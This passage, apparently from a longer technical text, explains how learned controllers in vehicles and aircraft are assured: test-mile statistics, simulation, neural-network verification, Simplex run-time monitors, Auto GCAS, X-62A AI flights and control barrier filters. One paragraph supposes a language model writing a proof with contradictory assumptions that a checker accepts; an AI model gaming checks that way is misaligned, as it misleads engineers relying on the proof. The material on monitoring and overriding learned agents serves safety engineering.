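There is good reason to doubt such figures. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in every previous project. After ten successes in ten attempts, and with no other knowledge, the probability that the eleventh project succeeds is 11/12, far too low to support a claim about rare failures. Thirty years later, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini noted that expensive analyses predicting very rare accidents still often turn out to be wrong. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself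 justify driving fewer test miles, although it does let developers use knowledge from earlier vehicles.

Even with a well-founded prior, the assessor who starts at 90% would still need about 750 million hours to support the aviation target. If deaths occur during the test, the conservative method also requires much more evidence than the classical one. To show that autonomous cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues require 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the classical calculation.

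Testing is more practical for machines in restricted places. For an industrial or agricultural vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, the 90% prior reduces the test from about 3,000 miles to under 1,000. The port could drive either distance in a few weeks, but driving alone could not show that the tractor will almost never kill anyone.

### What Waymo's miles now support

One company has since driven roughly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

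| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The comparison is difficult because Waymo must report any alleged injury to the US road safety regulator, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo corrects the human figure for this underreporting in the last row of the table. It leaves out freeways and weights human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, had applied the same approach to the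 first 56.7 million miles.

The difference is too large to be explained by chance. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have had about 58. An observed count of 3 is compatible with a true average of up to about 9, still far below 58.

Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial scrapes from the federal records, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix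 to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not do the same analysis for Waymo's competitors because the regulator does not make companies report their mileage.

Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. A city might reasonably want a robot to match a sober and attentive driver. Waymo acknowledges the point but says nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The cities where they operate also get hardly any snow. Staff in a remote office can advise a car in a confusing situation, so the record reflects both the cars and the staff.

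Others say the crash data are incomplete (Hawkins, 2026). If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it, the delay can cause harm that crash data don't count. The data can also make the cars look worse than they are, because they ignore fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the files on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In one, an SUV driver tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

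The most important gap in the evidence concerns deaths. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. The fleet has grown much faster than he assumed. However, its 271.3 million miles can't be compared directly with the 275 million required, which must contain no deaths and involve one unchanged car, because Waymo pools many software versions. The national death rate also covers freeways, lorries and motorcycles. Waymo itself says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

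*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is therefore right about deaths but, given the insurance institute's study, too sceptical about injuries. The miles driven support the claim that Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes than human driving on ordinary streets in these cities. They do not yet support claims about deaths, driving in snow, or next month's software considered on its own.

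Waymo also collected these miles after it removed the driver, so it could not have used them to decide whether to do so. It says it approves each new software release through a separate process.

### Simulation and the search for failures

Developers can use simulation to give an agent more experience before release. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on real roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The value of those simulated miles depends on which situations the engineers simulate and how closely the simulator resembles the world.

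Engineers can take test situations from real events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Engineers can also list the factors that vary, such as time of day and cloud cover, and draw their values at random. Fremont and colleagues did this in the TaxiNet runs that exposed the problem with shadows.

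Random sampling wastes many runs on easy cases. A team at NASA has tried a more selective method on a similar camera-based taxiing system. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, describe a tool called SYSAI that chooses each run in the light of earlier ones:

1. SYSAI fits a statistical model to the runs so far, which predicts how the aircraft will behave for any combination of settings.
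2. It looks for settings where another run would teach it most, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.
3. It runs the flight simulator with those settings and adds the result to the model.

The choice matters because each run takes about three minutes, so running the million combinations of TaxiNet's six factors in sequence would take nearly six years.

He and Schumann compared two networks that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The first was good overall but slightly biased on one side of the line. The second did better on that side but made substantial errors far out on the other. When they ran the complete system from random starting positions, it performed satisfactorily with either network, because the steering controller tolerated the errors. In the TaxiNet tests, by contrast, the network's errors had sent aircraft off the runway. Engineers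 therefore have to test the whole system, because they cannot tell from the size of a network's errors alone whether the aircraft will be safe.

The analysis also exposed a gap in one set of training data. Its images came from aircraft that began at one end of the runway and taxied along it normally, so none showed what the camera would see if an aircraft joined halfway down. Whether this gap matters depends on whether the aircraft has permission to join there, and He and Schumann leave the designers to judge its importance.

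When engineers deliberately search for failures, the share of test runs that fail no longer estimates how often the system will fail in service. Suppose a tractor fails 50 of 500 simulated runs in fog and 5 of 500 in clear weather. The raw failure rate is 5.5%. If fog occupies 1% of working time, the expected rate in service is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.1%. To make this correction, engineers need to know how common each condition is, and they often don't know this for rare combinations.

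*Coverage* in simulation is how much of the range of conditions the runs have sampled. Covering every combination is rarely possible, so engineers often test every pair of settings instead. With six factors of ten settings each, that takes at least 100 runs, or five hours at three minutes per run. These runs would pair every hour of the day with every kind of cloud, but they could still miss a shadow that causes trouble only for a certain combination of hour, cloud and camera position. Covering every combination of three settings takes at least 1,000 runs, or about two days.

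Engineers measure the gap between a simulator and the real world by running the same situation in both. They can compare the network's outputs on real and simulated images of the same scene, or the paths that the real and simulated vehicles take after the same commands. The most useful check for safety is whether the same runs pass in both.

Suppose the port picks 50 situations that its tractor passed in simulation and repeats them on a closed track with dummies in place of people. If the tractor fails 3 of them, the simulation did not reveal a danger in 6% of the repeated situations. If the tractor passes all 50, the port can apply the formula from the start of this section, counting situations instead of hours. It can then claim, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 6% of the simulator's passes hide a danger.

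The port could repeat more cases, but it would need 3 million real trials to show that the simulator misses danger in at most one case in a million. Billions of simulated miles therefore cannot by themselves support a claim about very rare failures. Simulation is much better for finding faults, because a failure that engineers can reproduce on the track is real even if the simulator is crude.

### Proving things about a network

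A test checks one input at a time, while *formal verification* uses mathematics to check a whole range of inputs at once, including those nobody thought to try. For a neural network, engineers specify an input region and an output property, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output with that property.

A very small network is enough to show the method. Suppose it receives *e*, an aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, with left as negative, and returns *y*, the amount in km/h by which the aircraft should slow down. It has two neurons between input and output. Each one, like most neurons in modern networks, replaces a negative value with zero:

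- *h*₁ = max(0, *e*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, −*e*)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The engineers want to prove that the network never outputs a speed reduction of more than 1.5 km/h when the aircraft is within a metre of the line. The input region is −1 ≤ *e* ≤ 1 and the output property is *y* ≤ 1.5.

The verifier passes bounds through the network layer by layer. Since *e* lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but does not prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is too loose because the verifier treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as if both could be 1 at once, when one of them is always 0.

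The verifier can solve this by splitting the region in two. If *e* is between 0 and 1, then *h*₂ is zero, and if *e* is between −1 and 0, then *h*₁ is zero. In both cases *y* is at most 1. The two cases cover every input in the region, so the verifier has proved the property. If the property had been false, enough splitting would have led to an input that broke it, which engineers could use as a test case.

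Larger networks need the same two steps many more times. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons. Verifiers reduce the work by using tighter bounds that account for how neurons depend on each other. These bounds can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, to replace the very large table of advice in one version of the system. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or no turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks, including a limit on one of the scores whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

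The same paper proved that verifying networks of this kind is *NP-complete*. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network. In practice, verifiers succeed on some networks and run out of time on others of similar size.

Verifiers have improved substantially since then. Researchers have compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines tight bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors, won every year from 2021 to 2025. By 2022 the competition's problems included an image classifier, VGG-16, with about 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network.

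The comparison makes the newer tools look somewhat better than they are, because the input regions are so different. A region for ACAS Xu can cover a large part of the possible encounters between two aircraft, while a region for an image classifier usually contains one photograph and all the slight alterations of it. A proof for the classifier therefore shows that a little noise in that photograph cannot change the answer. It does not cover a second photograph taken ten metres further along the runway, and nobody can write down the region that contains every picture of a wet runway at dusk.

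### Proving things about the rest of the system

Zheng and colleagues respond to this difficulty by basing most of the proof on a description of the scene instead of the images. They want the perception network to produce an explicit list of objects and their positions, with a margin of error for each, that conventional software can use. In the port, engineers could then prove that the planning software never commands more than 7 km/h when the description contains an unknown object within 15 metres. They would write down each part's assumptions and guarantees. For example, the perception network's distances might be guaranteed accurate to half a metre when visibility is above 50 metres, and the planner would add that half metre to its 15-metre threshold.

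This arrangement makes the proof manageable because the planner deals with a short list of objects instead of millions of pixels. But the guarantee for the perception network is still statistical, so the port has to support it by testing, with all the limits of testing.

Writing these assumptions, promises and proofs takes skilled people a long time, but AI can now do some of the work. In a *machine-checked proof*, the author writes each step in a formal language, and a fairly small program called the proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Nobody has to trust the author of a proof that the checker has accepted, so a language model can write it.

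The checker does not test whether the theorem is the one the engineers needed. For example, a model might write a theorem about how the tractor behaves when visibility is both above 50 metres and below 40. Those conditions cannot both hold, so any conclusion follows from them and the checker will accept the proof. Zheng and colleagues recommend using language models to draft specifications, extract requirements from documents and look for missing assumptions. They would then check that the assumptions can all be true together, and that each specification derives from a real requirement and matches the system's observed behaviour.

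### What a proof leaves out

Littlewood and Strigini identified two weaknesses in proofs about software. The first is that proofs can contain mistakes. They expected better techniques to reduce these, and machine checking has greatly reduced them. The second, which they considered more fundamental, is that a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ from that description. For example, a proof about a network may assume exact arithmetic when the chip in the vehicle rounds its numbers.

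A proof may also establish the wrong property. The planner's proof covers only the objects in its description of the scene. If the perception network misses a person in dark clothing, the tractor can drive towards that person at 25 km/h without violating the proven property. The engineers could state the property in terms of real people, but then they would have to prove something about every image in which a person might appear.

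Finally, the inputs may fall outside the region the proof covers. The proof about the small taxiing network holds for every position within a metre of the centreline. The TaxiNet runs started as far as 8 metres away, and at that distance the small network would command a slowdown of 8 km/h, more than five times the proven limit. Software can easily check whether a distance is within a metre, provided the measurement is right. It is much harder to check whether the evidence still applies when the input is a camera image and the light has changed in a way the training data never included.

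## Switching from the learned controller to a backup

Testing and proof before release will miss some of a learned agent's failures, so engineers also monitor the agent while it works and override it when necessary. This is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it so that engineers could try new controllers on machines where a fault would be dangerous.

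A Simplex system has two controllers. The *primary controller* is capable but unverified, and it normally drives. The *backup controller* is simpler and verified, and its only job is to keep the system safe. A monitor chooses between them by repeating these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict where that command would take it by the next cycle.
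3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still succeed.

The monitor doesn't need information about the primary controller's goal. For example, a learned controller may drive straight toward a wall to park there, and the monitor allows this as long as the brakes could still stop the car in time.

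### Why obeying every limit now is not enough

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. Like the port's tractor speeding towards the yard boundary, the car is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. A monitor that acts only after a limit is broken will therefore act too late.

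The monitor has to keep the car in the safe set instead. The exact definition of a safe set uses the idea of *forward invariance*. A set of states *S* is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in *S* and uses that controller never leaves *S*:

if *x*(*t*₀) is in *S*, then *x*(*t*) is in *S* at every later time *t*

A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies within the constraint set. It depends on the controller as well as the vehicle, so a car has a larger safe set if its backup controller brakes hard than if it brakes gently.

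### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its backup brakes fully, which slows the car by 8 m/s every second, but the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The car will travel:

- 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres before the brakes respond
- 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking

The backup therefore needs 29 metres. At any speed *v*, it needs 0.2*v* + *v*²/16.

We can check that this rule gives a forward invariant set. Let *d* be the distance to the wall and *r* the part of the brake delay that remains, which is 0.2 seconds until the backup takes over. The car's spare distance is then

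*m* = *d* − *vr* − *v*²/16

Before the brakes respond, *d* shrinks at the same rate as *vr*. After that, it shrinks at the same rate as *v*²/16, so the spare distance *m* stays constant until the car stops. If *m* is zero or more when the backup takes over, the car never goes past the wall.

The monitor checks only once per cycle, so it must also account for whatever the primary controller might do before the next check. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the worst command is to accelerate at 3 m/s². In one cycle the car would travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, and the backup would then need 29.8 metres to stop. If the car is about 31.8 metres or more from the wall, the monitor can allow any command for one more cycle.

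Closer than that, the decision to switch depends on the command. At 31 metres, holding a steady speed for one cycle would leave the car 29 metres from the wall, which is just enough. Accelerating would leave it in almost the same place but moving faster, so it would be about 0.8 metres short of the distance it needs.

Engineers can rarely find such a neat formula for a more complicated machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, in which engineers define the safe set *implicitly*. In each cycle the monitor simulates the backup, starting from the predicted state, and checks whether the simulated vehicle stays within its limits. For the car at 31 metres, the two simulations look like this:

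| Time since the backup took over | After one cycle at steady speed | After one cycle of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 29.0 m away at 20.0 m/s | 29.0 m away at 20.3 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 25.0 m away at 20.0 m/s | 24.9 m away at 20.3 m/s |
| 1.2 s | 9.0 m away at 12.0 m/s | 8.6 m away at 12.3 m/s |
| 2.2 s | 1.0 m away at 4.0 m/s | 0.3 m away at 4.3 m/s |
| End | Stops at the wall | Hits the wall at 3.6 m/s |

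The monitor would allow the steady speed and reject the acceleration. It only has to check whether one state is in the safe set, which is much easier than mapping the whole set. In practice, engineers would add a buffer so the car stops short of the wall.

A simulation covers only a few seconds, but the vehicle has to stay safe indefinitely. The simulation must therefore end with the vehicle in a state that engineers already know will remain safe. A car's backup might end with the car parked. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup might end by circling in clear airspace, and a spacecraft's might end in a safe orbit. With a longer simulation, the backup may be able to reach safety from more places, but predictions become less accurate further into the future.

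### What the guarantee depends on

The system never leaves the safe set. It starts there, and in every cycle the monitor either allows a command that keeps it there or gives control to the backup, which also keeps it there.

This argument makes no assumption about how the primary controller chooses its commands. It could be a neural network, a person or a random number generator. Developers can also retrain it without repeating the safety proof, which is a big advantage when nobody can fully specify what a learned controller should do. But the guarantee does depend on four other things:

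- **The dynamics model.** If a wet road halves the braking to 4 m/s², the backup needs 54 metres. A car that starts braking at 29 metres will hit the wall at 14 m/s.
- **The sensors.** If they overestimate the distance by 2 metres, a car with no spare distance will hit the wall at nearly 6 m/s. The distance should also come from somewhere other than the network that steers the car.
- **Timing.** Every extra tenth of a second before the brakes respond adds 2 metres. If the engine also keeps pulling during the brake delay, the monitor must allow 33.4 metres instead of 31.8.
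- **A backup that exists.** Braking works for a wall, but it won't help a car that is stuck on a railway crossing with a train coming.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that timing is a particular problem for learned controllers. Neural networks usually run on operating systems and graphics processors designed to be fast on average, so an individual answer can arrive late. The researchers divided one computer into two isolated parts, one for the neural network and the other for the monitor, the backup and the safety-critical sensing and control. If the network misses a deadline, the monitor can switch to the backup. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and it handled the learned controller's unsafe behaviour in both.

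Engineers also have to decide when to switch back to the primary controller. If the monitor does this as soon as the danger has passed, the primary controller may immediately cause it again, and the machine may flip rapidly between the two. This can wear out its parts or make it unstable. Hobbs and colleagues describe a *latched* design, which keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a person checking the problem.

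Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller. In practice, the backup's model, sensors and timing are never perfect, so it will sometimes fail. Suppose it fails in one of every 10,000 emergencies. If the primary controller causes an emergency every hour, the whole system will fail about once in 10,000 hours. If it causes one every thousand hours, the system will fail about once in 10 million hours.

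Run-time assurance also adds cost and parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using it when a simple controller can do the job or when engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively.

### A backup for fighter pilots

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes control from the human pilot when a fighter aircraft is about to fly into the ground.

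Hobbs and colleagues recount a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

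Auto GCAS defines its safe set implicitly. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the path plus a buffer touches the terrain, the system begins the recovery. On the F-16 it always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, which engineers could verify in advance. The system keeps control until the aircraft will clear the ground.

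Its designers ranked their priorities in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Auto GCAS exists to prevent collisions, but doing so is its lowest priority because an unnecessary recovery can itself cause an accident. The system therefore must not activate during aerial refuelling or when a part it relies on has failed. For example, a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

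To avoid interfering, the system has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Avoiding nuisance recoveries matters for safety as well as comfort, because pilots who distrust the system may switch it off.

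The test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and representative, they show with 95% confidence that the system fails at most once in about 560 recoveries. Because a pilot rarely needs Auto GCAS, a failure rate that high would matter less than it would in a system that had to work every minute.

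Auto GCAS has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the latest count in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. If both figures are right, Auto GCAS could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. AFRL moved the technology to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of aircraft.

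This is strong evidence that an automatic backup can save lives without controlling how the pilot flies. It is weaker evidence about learned agents in open environments, because Auto GCAS solves a fairly easy problem. The ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and a single manoeuvre is nearly always enough to avoid it.

### Flying learned agents on a test aircraft

The US Air Force has used similar protection to test learned agents on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Its automatic *safety trips* disconnect the experimental software and return control to a pilot if the aircraft exceeds set limits.

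From 1 to 16 December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights. Some fought simulated opponents at long range and others practised close-range dogfighting. An official on one of the programmes told AFRL that the design of the safety trips was key to the pace of testing. The team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, without running into airworthiness or safety problems. Engineers could also switch from one agent to another in minutes.

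In 2023, the X-62A flew the first dogfights between an AI agent and human pilots, who were in ordinary F-16s. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team started with defensive manoeuvres before letting the agent attack. Over 21 test flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

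Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disengage the agent at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. They did not have to take control during the earlier test flights either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The agents had learned to fight in billions of simulations that left out the airframe's structural limits, so the team added these limits before the real flights.

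The safety pilots' record is weak evidence of how reliable the agents were. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without an intervention would be consistent with pilots needing to intervene on about one flight in seven. The flights are better evidence of Simplex's advantage for developers, since the team could keep changing the agents because the protection around them stayed the same.

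### The cost of caution

A monitor that switches too early is safe but annoying, and may make the machine useless. If engineers always assumed a wet road, the monitor in the wall example would intervene at 54 metres instead of 29, even on a dry day. The true safe set is often hard to calculate, so engineers tend to use a smaller one that they can prove is safe. The monitor then switches away from the primary controller in many situations from which the backup could easily have recovered.

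One remedy is to have several backups. Suppose a stopped lorry blocks the road and the next lane is empty. With the same brakes and delay as before, a car at 30 m/s needs about 62 metres to stop. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it needs only about 53 metres to move 3 metres across and pass the lorry. At 20 m/s, braking needs less room than swerving, about 29 metres rather than 35. A car with both backups can therefore leave its primary controller in charge until it is about 53 metres from the lorry at 30 m/s, or about 29 metres at 20 m/s.

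In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) present a general method for this. Before the robot operates, engineers calculate the states from which each backup can recover. They do this separately for different conditions, so that the limits for the hardest conditions don't apply in easier ones. During operation, the monitor combines the results that apply to the current conditions. It can also switch between backups to recover faster.

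They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to follow a path, first in simulation and then on real hardware. The system remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose primary controller had learned by imitating examples. Each decision took the monitor 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the control cycle. Most of the heavy calculation happens in advance, so the method suits small computers. However, engineers must analyse every backup and show that switching between them is safe.

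Multiple backups can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. If it has a separate backup for each danger, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the geofence in the process. A single system that handles both dangers could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. For an agent with limited authority, this choice determines whether it can enter an area without permission during an emergency.

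Another remedy is to give the monitor better information. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a conventional program checks laser measurements for obstacles that a car's neural network has missed. Engineers can prove that the program will detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. But if it finds a dangerous obstacle that the network missed, it can only bring the car to a full stop, so the car may stop more often than necessary.

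*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Simplex pioneer Sha, makes two changes to this design. When the monitor rejects a command, it reports which limit the command would break and requests another from the learned system. The learned system might then slow down or steer around the obstacle instead of stopping. If the new command passes the check, the car uses it. Otherwise the backup takes over.

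This change keeps the original guarantee because every command the car carries out has either passed the monitor's check or come from the backup. The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe command and that the backup always has a safe command available. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds however badly the learned system responds to the monitor.

The other, more controversial change lets the monitor use some of the learned system's own outputs, which safety standards normally forbid. For example, lane positions help the monitor tell an obstacle in the car's path from one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues show that the original guarantee about missed obstacles can still hold under certain conditions. They mapped how faults can spread between parts of the software. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent if neither depends on the other's output.

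The result is useful, but two programs that are "independent" in this narrow sense can still fail at the same time because they use the same sensors. Low sun might cause one network to miss a stopped car and another to misplace the lane markings. The laser check could then find the stopped car but wrongly place it in the next lane. Developers who use this method should test how often the two networks fail together.

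Another way to limit how much caution reduces performance is to change an unsafe command slightly instead of replacing it. One mathematical tool for this is the control barrier function.

### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, has turned these ideas into requirements for aircraft designers. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) covers any function that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process, including machine learning. ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft.

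The standard surrounds the unassured function with four components. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, a recovery function acts as the backup, and a switch selects which output the aircraft uses. Designers must develop all four to the level of assurance that a safety assessment calls for. They must also:

- set bounds that keep the aircraft safe, and a threshold inside those bounds at which the recovery function takes over
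- measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery
- ensure that switching does not cause harmful jolts
- give the recovery function only data that the input manager has assured
- detect and handle failures of the four components themselves

In the wall example, the wall is the bound, and a monitor that ignores the details of each command would use a threshold of 31.8 metres.

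The requirement for assured data affects Synergistic Simplex. ASTM lets the input manager accept data from unassured sources if it checks that the values are in range and consistent with other measurements. A wrong lane position could easily be in range, so a designer who wanted to use lane positions from an unassured source would need another measurement to compare them with.

Designers must also determine the system's *coverage*, which is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it. If a monitor works in all weather but the system's one recovery function works only on dry runways, the coverage includes only dry runways. Designers must ensure that nobody uses the system outside its coverage.

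ASTM recommends, but does not require, an acceptable rate of false alarms and measures to prevent frequent switching. It also recommends that designers not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed primary function.

ASTM first published the standard in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. This edition also lets developers upgrade the unassured function after certification with fewer changes to the approval, much as the X-62A team could replace its agents between flights. Following the standard is not enough to earn a certificate. When ASTM wrote the standard, aviation authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such functions, and ASTM expected it to help provide a way to approve them.

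The standard also does not address operation outside the calculated coverage. An aircraft certified for dry runways can still encounter unexpected rain, so its designers need a way to detect the change in conditions and a plan for what the aircraft should do next.

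## Correcting unsafe commands as they are issued

A Simplex monitor can only let a command through or hand control to the backup. A *safety filter* can also change the command, but only as far as safety requires. Suppose a learned controller commands a car to accelerate towards a wall when the most it can safely do is hold its speed. A Simplex monitor would hand control to the backup, which would brake fully, while a safety filter would hold the speed steady.

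Like a switch, a filter has to keep the machine inside its safe set, however the primary controller chooses its commands.

### Finding the closest safe command

The usual tool is a *control barrier function*, *h*(*x*). It gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard condition, which in its simplest form is

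*ḣ* ≥ −*αh*

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a positive number the designers choose. Far inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly, but near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. With *α* = 1 per second, *h* can lose at most about 63% of its value in one second, so it never drops below zero.

In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

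minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² over all commands *u* in *U*, subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

Here, *u*_des is the command from the primary controller, *u* is the command the filter sends, and *U* is the set of commands the machine can carry out. If *u*_des already meets the condition, the filter sends it unchanged. When a command has several parts, such as acceleration and roll rate, designers weight each part because the units are not comparable.

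Take the car from the previous section, again with brakes that slow it by *a* = 8 m/s² but this time without the brake delay. It needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so the spare distance is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

If the car accelerates at *u*, the distance *d* shrinks at rate *v* and the speed grows at rate *u*. That gives *ḣ* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*. Putting this into the condition and rearranging it gives a limit on acceleration:

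*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

For a car moving at 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance *h* | Highest permitted acceleration, *α* = 1 | Highest permitted acceleration, *α* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 75 m | +22 m/s² | +142 m/s² |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² | +22 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

At 100 metres the filter does not interfere, because no ordinary car can accelerate at 22 m/s². At 40 metres with *α* = 1, the car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. At 25 metres it must brake fully.

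The larger *α* is, the later and more abruptly the filter acts. It would first correct a car holding 20 m/s at 45 metres with *α* = 1, but at 29 metres with *α* = 5.

The distance *d* alone would not work as *h*. Its rate of change is −*v*, which does not contain *u*, so the filter could not affect the condition by adjusting *u*. Designers have to include the car's speed and braking power in *h*. This is the hard part for a complicated machine, and Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe set the key challenge of the method.

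The closest safe command now may also be a poor choice over the next minute. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that a filter can make a well-behaved system circle endlessly, drift away without limit or settle in the wrong place. For example, if a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, the closest safe command to "straight ahead" may be to stop, and the robot may stand in front of the pillar forever. In simulations of simple systems, the researchers removed some of the places where the system gets stuck by tuning the primary controller and the filter together.

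Filters for limits that are hard to write down can have a similar problem. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a robot whose filter had learned from examples of failure. The filter stopped the robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also from lifting the bag.

### Switches and filters on the same spacecraft

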